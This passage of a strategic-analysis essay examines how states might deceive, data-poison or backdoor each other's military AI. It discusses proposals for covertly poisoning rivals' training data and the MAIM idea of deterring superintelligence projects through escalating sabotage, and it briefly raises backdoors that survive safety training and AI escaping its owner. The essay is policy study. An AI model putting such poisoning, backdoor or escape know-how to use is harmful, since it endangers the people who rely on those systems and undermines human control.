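The opposite argument is that A, the attacker, can't be sure in advance that its netting will fool B's model. If the deception fails in peacetime, A may lose only the use of that trick, but if A has started a war relying on it, A could lose the war. A would also have to coordinate the deception with the rest of its opening attack, many parts of which could fail too.

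Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a similar point about missiles on mobile launchers. AI might help an attacker find the launchers by combining drone and satellite images. But to destroy them all, the attacker would have to track every launcher at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. Horowitz expects an attacker to hesitate because so many things could go wrong.

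In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI could be as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding its forces, and that the resulting uncertainty could strengthen deterrence. If Chinese camouflage can fool American AI, for instance, an American president can't be confident of destroying China's mobile nuclear missiles in a first strike. China then has less reason to fear such a strike and less reason to launch early.

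The effect of a deception depends on what the fooled AI was used for. If A's netting hides missiles kept for retaliation, B has less reason to strike them first, but if it hides missiles moving up for a surprise attack, A has more reason to launch that attack. A may intend the first use, but if B discovers the netting, it can't tell which use A intends.

Geist's earlier paper with Andrew Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), argued that AI for tracking a rival's missiles could be destabilising even if it didn't work well, so long as the rival believed it might work well. A fragile system would calm the rival only if the rival knew how fragile it was. China's leaders could therefore have a trick that works against American AI and still fear the AI, because they weren't sure the trick would work.

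Commanders' caution is another source of restraint. Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work and want control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reason not to hand critical decisions to AI that an enemy might fool. American policy since 2022 has explicitly required a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to give up such decisions. Commanders who distrust AI also have a reason to keep human analysts, radios and paper maps. With those backups in place, an attacker would gain less by exploiting the AI.

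An attacker has no reason to hurry if a flaw is as hard to fix as those in the Go program KataGo. Hoffman expects attacks on learned defences to stop working soon because the defences keep changing, but that may be true only of an individual attack rather than of the underlying flaw.

Horowitz thinks both the pessimists and the optimists may be right at different times. People often trust a new technology too much at first. In 2003, for example, operators of American Patriot missiles trusted the system when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies, and shot them down. After such failures, people may trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. With experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance. An attacker would gain most from fooling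 a rival's AI in the early period, when the rival relies on it too readily.

Horowitz also thinks the risk a state takes with AI depends on how sure it is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A confident state can keep slow but familiar procedures, while one that fears losing its arsenal may accept unreliable AI in order to react faster. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted, and thinks confidence helps explain why senior American officials have shown so little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. But his argument mainly concerns nuclear weapons. A government may be careful with those and much less careful with the AI that finds ships or launchers, and a war could start with either.

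### What each case has to assume

Schelling's rule for unequal stakes helps show where the two cases differ. The table applies it to two identical states, using invented numbers. As before, *g* is what a side gains by surprising its rival, and *l* is what it loses by being surprised.

| What both states believe | *g* | *l* | Highest risk of attack each will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can fool the other's AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
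| Each is sure it can blind the other, and fears the same | 0.9 | 2 | 5% |
| As above, but a deception works only 70% of the time and a failure leaves no gain | 0.63 | 2 | 16% |
| Each doubts its own AI so much that it expects no gain from surprise | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| As above, but each can defend itself adequately without AI | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |

With the same flaws on both sides, the tolerable risk can fall to a tenth of its original level or rise above it. Leaders who think mainly about the rival's flaws are near the second row, and those who think mainly about their own are near the fourth. Doubt about the deception helps, but in this example it raises the figure only from 5 to 16 per cent. The last row requires fallbacks that leave each side able to defend itself. Fallbacks also help in the second row, because they reduce what their owner loses from a surprise and what the rival can gain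 from it.

The case for danger therefore assumes that leaders believe their engineers' promises, that the target has no adequate substitute for its AI, and that the opportunity will soon close. It also assumes that the expected gain outweighs the losses from a war between nuclear powers, which is the hardest assumption to defend. The case for caution assumes that leaders understand how unreliable their own AI is and that their fallbacks will work under attack. Both assumptions are doubtful in a force that has just adopted AI. Maintaining old skills takes time and money, and a commander who has used a good targeting model every day for three years may have become slower at working from a map.

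### What Chinese officers and experts have written

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), openly plan to attack the systems that connect an enemy's forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two of the PLA's main concepts. *System destruction warfare* means paralysing an enemy by striking critical points such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. *Multi-domain precision warfare* means using AI to help find and hit weak points in an enemy's military systems. According to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), the PLA also sees using AI in command as a chance to challenge the long dominance of American and NATO forces.

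In recent years the PLA has adopted what it calls "counter-AI warfare", which Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham explain in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). The PLA's newspaper has advised attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Troops might corrupt the data with poisoned examples, or with coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another, and confuse the algorithms with specially designed inputs. They could also bomb the data centres, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity on useless data. Chinese companies already sell camouflage against radar and infrared sensors, and inflatable decoy radar vehicles with moving parts.

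In a night exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting took to be Red's artillery, and the targets appeared to explode in waves. Many were decoys. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. The Red commander had prepared the deception in advance, but he benefited from letting Blue fire first. Some tricks against AI favour the side that waits, and an army that expects such tricks has a reason to hesitate.

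Chinese experts are much less confident about China's own AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studies the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead. Some worried that China had too little combat data for training because it had not fought a war in more than forty years, and experts at one naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others warned that doctored inputs could fool neural networks, and that decoys and camouflage could fool Chinese sensors.

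Several concerns in those articles resemble the ones in the CSET studies. The articles argue that AI is harder to trust when its owner can't know whether an enemy has penetrated the network. Some argue that cyberattacks could start or widen a war because they are fast and can't all be stopped. Most of the experts whom Bresnick cites believe that emerging technologies could weaken strategic stability, in part by making pre-emptive strikes more common. They still want China to develop military AI because they think it offers the PLA's best chance of winning.

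These articles show what Chinese specialists discuss among themselves, which may differ from what commanders believe. Some of these specialists had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the bluntest criticism. The articles are also at least four years old. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. They found the PLA experimenting in every domain of war, usually with small budgets and often with deadlines of three to six months. If the PLA puts new models into service that quickly, an exploit tailored to one of them might not work for long. But many of these purchases are probably prototypes, and buying a prototype doesn't mean the PLA has replaced a system in the field.

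The evidence on dependence is mixed. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which suggests that some officers may struggle without it. But the PLA's newspaper has warned commanders against relying too much on technology, and recommends exercises in which they practise spotting and overruling bad AI advice. If such training works, it will give the PLA a fallback that makes deceiving its AI less useful. Public sources don't show how many officers receive this training.

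### What Americans have written and built

As far as the public record shows, American research on the subject is mostly defensive. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created a programme called GARD to make AI harder to deceive. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, runs TrojAI, which looks for backdoors in models. DARPA's newer SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks American battlefield AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The same skills could be used to attack Chinese AI, and Singer and Graham make a similar point about Chinese companies' tools for testing models.

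Some Americans want to use such skills offensively. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime. Conti's suggestions include recruiting an engineer inside a rival's programme and introducing small errors over time to avoid a noticeable sudden change. C4ISRNET's opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes, among other measures, polluting the data behind Chinese language models and damaging AI hardware with radio-frequency weapons. These personal proposals don't show that the government has adopted such a policy.

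Conti's plan, like Stuxnet, would use an exploit early without starting a war early. A rival might respond by going back to slower human decisions, which Conti counts as a success because the rival would lose the benefit of its AI. He recognises that rivals could poison American data in return, and that China could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians. But the plan could also create the conditions for Hoffman and Kim's deliberate route. If China discovered during a confrontation over Taiwan that the United States had begun secretly poisoning its data in a calmer year, it would have to decide quickly what else the United States had tampered with.

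Meanwhile, the Pentagon is adopting AI faster. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and accepts the risks of imperfectly aligned AI as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. An aligned AI system pursues the goals its users intend. CNAS points out that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same methods can help detect both. It also describes an experiment in which models with planted backdoors passed standard safety tests, and further safety training failed to remove them. Faster adoption could leave American forces more dependent on AI before anyone has found a good way to check it.

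### Doctrine and intent

A 2015 Chinese military text quoted by Schneider states that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war". Statements like this show that Chinese planners value speed and expect to attack command systems, but they don't establish that China would attack American networks before a war had properly begun. A planner could want to cripple those networks in the first hour of a war without wanting the war to start sooner. American plans for opening a war could also lead a Chinese reader to conclude that the United States would attack first.

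Evidence of intent to strike early might be a plan that set the date of an attack by the expected life of an exploit, or an exercise in which a force attacked during a crisis because its rival was about to replace a system. None of the Chinese or American writings described here contains such evidence. Its absence is only weakly reassuring, because governments keep such plans secret and a recently discovered exploit might not appear in any written plan. The public evidence supports the claim that both countries expect to attack or deceive each other's AI in a war, but not the claim that either would start a war to use an exploit before it stopped working.

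Misreading doctrine could be dangerous even if neither side means to strike early. Chinese experts who fear undetected penetration may treat an American article about data poisoning as evidence of an operation already under way. American planners may read Chinese writing on paralysing networks as a schedule for an attack. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick urges Americans to "right-size the threat" by considering the PLA's weaknesses as well as its strengths. This advice is relevant because a state that overestimates its rival's ability to blind it will expect to lose more by waiting.

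### Proposed restraints and the talks of 2026

Hoffman suggests that states explore mutual restraint on the most destabilising operations against AI. One example is planting backdoors in widely shared models, which could expose hospitals and power companies to attack as well as armies. Another is flooding public collections of malware with false samples. Hoffman and Kim want the United States to commit itself to restraint in operations against AI systems that carry a significant risk of escalation. CSIS warns that a state disrupting its rival's algorithms in wartime should avoid blinding the rival so completely that it triggers an automatic nuclear response.

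Such limits would be hard to check. An intruder who only copies a model uses much the same access as one who plans to sabotage it, and a state can't prove that it has no exploit. The two sides would also have to say which systems were off limits. If B asked A to leave its missile-warning AI alone, it would reveal which system it most feared losing. A state could avoid some of this by making a general promise not to interfere with nuclear command. But where the same sensors serve both nuclear and conventional forces, it might break the promise without meaning to.

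Other proposals deal with accidents and misunderstandings. CNAS (2021) recommended that states share information about military AI and notify one another about its use. Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a Cold War arrangement between the American and Soviet navies. He also notes that about sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that the United States and China commit to testing any AI used for nuclear, military or crisis decisions, including for a bias towards escalation. Neither government would have to reveal its models or secret data. Testing would help with AI that gives bad advice without having been tampered with, but a model with a hidden backdoor could still pass.

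A state can take some of the most useful measures alone, without trusting its rival. For armed forces in general, Schneider and Macdonald recommend backups and manual skills much like those Schneider wants for nuclear command, and networks that can split into smaller ones and keep working. Schneider accepts that these measures sacrifice some digital performance and take training time for skills that are less effective in good conditions. But the rival can see at least some of the measures in exercises, and if it sees a force fight competently with its AI switched off, it learns that fooling the AI will not win the war.

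The American and Chinese governments agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but did not explain what they would be, while the Chinese account included a call for AI to remain under human control.

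The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That commitment would go beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but according to Voice of America it appeared in none of the written statements from the talks. Neither government appears to have announced any limit on poisoning, deceiving or attacking the other's military AI.

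Even a firm rule on human control would not reduce A's temptation in the strait, since A's human leaders would be making the decision themselves. The rule would help B only if the person checking the model had another way to see the launchers. The incident channel could help more, particularly after an AI failure that neither side intended. It would be harder to use after B found the altered photographs. B would have to tell A what it had discovered, A would probably deny everything, and B would still not know whether its model worked.

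## A proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the vulnerability of AI to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns AI projects still under development, not weapons already in use. It argues that a state racing for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that states that expect this won't race. The three call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

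The goal of this race is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Replying to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals would fear it because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around a rival's nuclear deterrent. The state could promise to use its lead peacefully, but no rival could rely on that promise. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a lead to come from an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have a reason to stop the project.

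### From spying to missiles

A state would first spy on a rival's project to learn how far it had got. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could start with mild sabotage and go further if that failed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describe the steps:

- covert sabotage, such as poisoning a model;
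- open cyberattacks on the project;
- physical attacks on data centres or on the supply of AI chips;
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating one step at a time gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's project. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss where the red lines are, and accept inspections. They would put data centres in rural areas, where a strike would endanger fewer civilians, according to Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

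Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. They want the projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other", and in 2025 they thought this was still true because the largest data centres were too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories had lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the best AI chips for months or years.

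### Reasons to sabotage sooner

A can openly threaten to hit B's data centre with a missile, but the cyber commitment problem prevents it from openly threatening to use its secret access to the computers B is using to train a model. The violent steps therefore make more lasting threats than the mildest ones, which depend on exploits that can stop working. A security upgrade by B could leave A with no option short of bombing.

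Suppose A fears that B's model will give B dominance, in which case A would lose 100. Sabotage would stop the project, but A would lose 10 from retaliation. In six months A will know whether the project is dangerous. If A is certain to keep its access until then, it should wait, since it can still stop a dangerous project and will avoid the loss of 10 if the project is harmless.

Now B announces that in three months it will move all its training to a sealed site. If A waits, it will learn the truth too late to act. Sabotage today means a loss of 10 for A, while waiting means an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability that the project is dangerous, so A should act if it puts that probability above 10 per cent. The announcement has given A a reason to attack a project that is probably harmless, even though it hasn't made the project any more dangerous.

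A sudden breakthrough would have the same effect, because A would again find out too late. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that surprised senior American officials. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay uses R1 to show that watching chips and data centres isn't enough, because DeepSeek credited better algorithms for part of the gain. A government that knows it can miss such an advance has less reason to feel safe when its spies report nothing unusual.

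The red line is also hard to place. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. But MIRI expects AI to take over research gradually, so a rival could keep advancing without taking any single step that clearly justified an attack. MIRI also thinks this line is about the latest point at which a state could still react, which gives a cautious state a reason to act before anyone crosses it.

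B may also decide to attack first if it thinks A will attack as soon as B looks close to superintelligence. Arnold describes this as a pre-emptive spiral, much like the one between Schelling's householder and burglar. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that sabotage can be advantageous even without such fears. In his simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable, while adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control can make cooperation possible.

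### Reasons to wait

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore a version saved before the damage. It cites Stuxnet's limited damage, and expects data centre operators to cut the power before an attack on their hardware did much more. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that algorithms and chips would keep improving whatever happened to any one data centre. Eventually a state could surpass today's most capable AI without a large, exposed site.

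The table extends the example of A and B. The middle column covers the case where sabotage stops the project, and the last column covers the case where it spares A only a quarter of the loss.

| Chance that A can still sabotage the project in six months | Act now if danger is above (sabotage stops the project) | Act now if danger is above (sabotage prevents a quarter of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | Never |
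| 90% | 53% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 57% |
| 0% | 10% | 40% |

In this invented example, A's expected loss of access matters even when sabotage works poorly. But if sabotage prevented only a tenth of the loss, A would never have reason to use it, because A would gain at most 10 and lose 10 in retaliation.

A may also have a better use for its access than sabotage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let the United States develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) first and then copy it. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. A state with that plan would want its spies to remain undetected, and sabotage could expose them and ruin the AI it planned to copy. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, copying has higher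 stealth than sabotage.

The threat of retaliation is a strong reason to avoid physical attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Covert sabotage is harder to deter, because the attacker may hope that nobody will trace it. Mueller also points out that a state losing the race may accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for greater damage to the leader's.

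The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest for covert sabotage, which is less likely than a missile strike to start a war immediately. Sabotage could still lead to war if B traced it and retaliated on a larger scale.

How much A has to lose is uncertain too. James Fearon, in another chapter of the same volume, doubts that AGI could make a state confident enough to try to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could use submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, or smuggle bombs in by sea, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If these obstacles reduced A's possible loss from 100 to 40, and sabotage would stop the project, the threshold when access is about to end would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. But even if Fearon is right, A's leaders would act on what they believed about AGI.

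In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in all of them. They think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If B finished first, it would be tempted to protect its monopoly by sabotaging A's project before A caught up.

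### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. The replies below come from Hendrycks and Khoja and from defenders of MAIM who commented beneath the article.

| What nuclear deterrence has | Why MAIM may lack it | Defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|
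| A clear red line | AI advances gradually | Fully automated AI research is one line, and talks can settle others |
| Attacks that the target can see coming | States may hide or disperse projects, and outsiders may misjudge their abilities | Frontier projects still need large data centres |
| An attacker the target can identify | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
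| Forces that can retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack using advanced AI | MAIM depends on sabotage beforehand, not on retaliation |
| Retaliation that is almost certain to succeed | Owners can rebuild data centres or move their training | Security is poor and the chip supply is fragile |
| Weapons that stay under control | An AI system might escape its owner | The danger gives other states another reason to stop the project |
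| A shared understanding of the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet | Spies and cyber forces already prepare for such work |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a system based on sabotage doesn't need every feature of one based on retaliation. But in Schelling's account, crisis stability depends on forces that can survive a first strike, and waiting is more dangerous without them. A government that waits too long to sabotage an AI project may lose both the race and its means of stopping the winner. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

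*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the loss from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a gain of about 122 to justify striking. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the attacker needs a gain of 9,100. Secure forces therefore make waiting safer for both sides. The paper assumes that the winner of the AGI race becomes so dominant that the loser can't retaliate, so holding back offers no protection. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which Fearon's argument contradicts.

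Another objection is that MAIM may not give a state enough reason to stop. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival destroys it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged project wastes 10. Racing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 9 per cent chance of success, so a rival's sabotage would have to work about 91 per cent of the time to deter the state.

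Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if a state races anyway. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods may steer it towards safer ones, and protecting its project will take money and effort away from research. This is a more modest claim than saying that no state will race. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race for superintelligence would create. That is partly fair, since states could be tempted to sabotage each other even without a doctrine. But a doctrine would encourage them to prepare such attacks and to expect them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

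Role-playing exercises offer a little evidence. In games that David Abecassis describes in his MIRI essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other secretly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that in another game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. These exercises don't predict what real governments would do, but they support the view that beliefs about what the winner would gain drive the urge to act early.

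### What governments have said

American policy statements have stressed winning the AI race. The US AI Action Plan of 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". That goal is hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which neither side tries to pull decisively ahead.

Washington has also threatened to punish some of the attacks that MAIM relies on. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that American strategy still has a significant gap and recommends that the United States credibly commit to responding to the theft or sabotage of its AI, for example with economic sanctions. If such commitments worked, they would protect American projects from the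 sabotage that is supposed to restrain them.

Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden defeat. If that is still true, Beijing has little reason to rush to sabotage American projects.

### Red lines, inspections and better security

An earlier red line would give both sides more time. MIRI suggests drawing it at the production of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily than a model's abilities. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can also deter, and note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though the United States hasn't said exactly what would provoke a response. Mueller adds that a precise line lets a rival go right up to it. But a vague line leaves both A and B uncertain about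 what crosses it, and A may then act on a false alarm.

Inspections would deal with the cause of such alarms. If A could count on learning in time that B had begun a recursion, it could wait. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware for military systems. Mueller warns that openness can also help a rival plan an attack. MIRI considers it circular to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, because A needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

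The proposals conflict most over security. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their own in case the promises fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours projects that can withstand attack. If a state kept strengthening its defences despite warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. One of the defenders who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. B would then be in the most danger just before its new site was ready.

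B may not be entirely safe even after the site opens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security rules out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence will depend on the threat of missiles, which they call "dangerously unstable". A missile strike on a nuclear power is unlikely, but A might consider one if it believed B was about to win and A had no milder way to stop it.

B can reduce the risk by improving its security early. In the example, if A sees only a 5 per cent chance that B's project is dangerous, A has no reason to attack even when it is about to lose access. If B waits until A puts the chance at 30 per cent, the same upgrade gives A a reason to attack. B could also keep the date of the upgrade secret, although an intruder already inside its computers might find the plans.

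Keeping backups in several places would also help, by limiting the damage sabotage can do. Mueller notes that many such measures pose little or no threat to other countries, but that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency. He also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. The US government has limited influence over such claims because AI companies have a strong incentive to make them when seeking investors.
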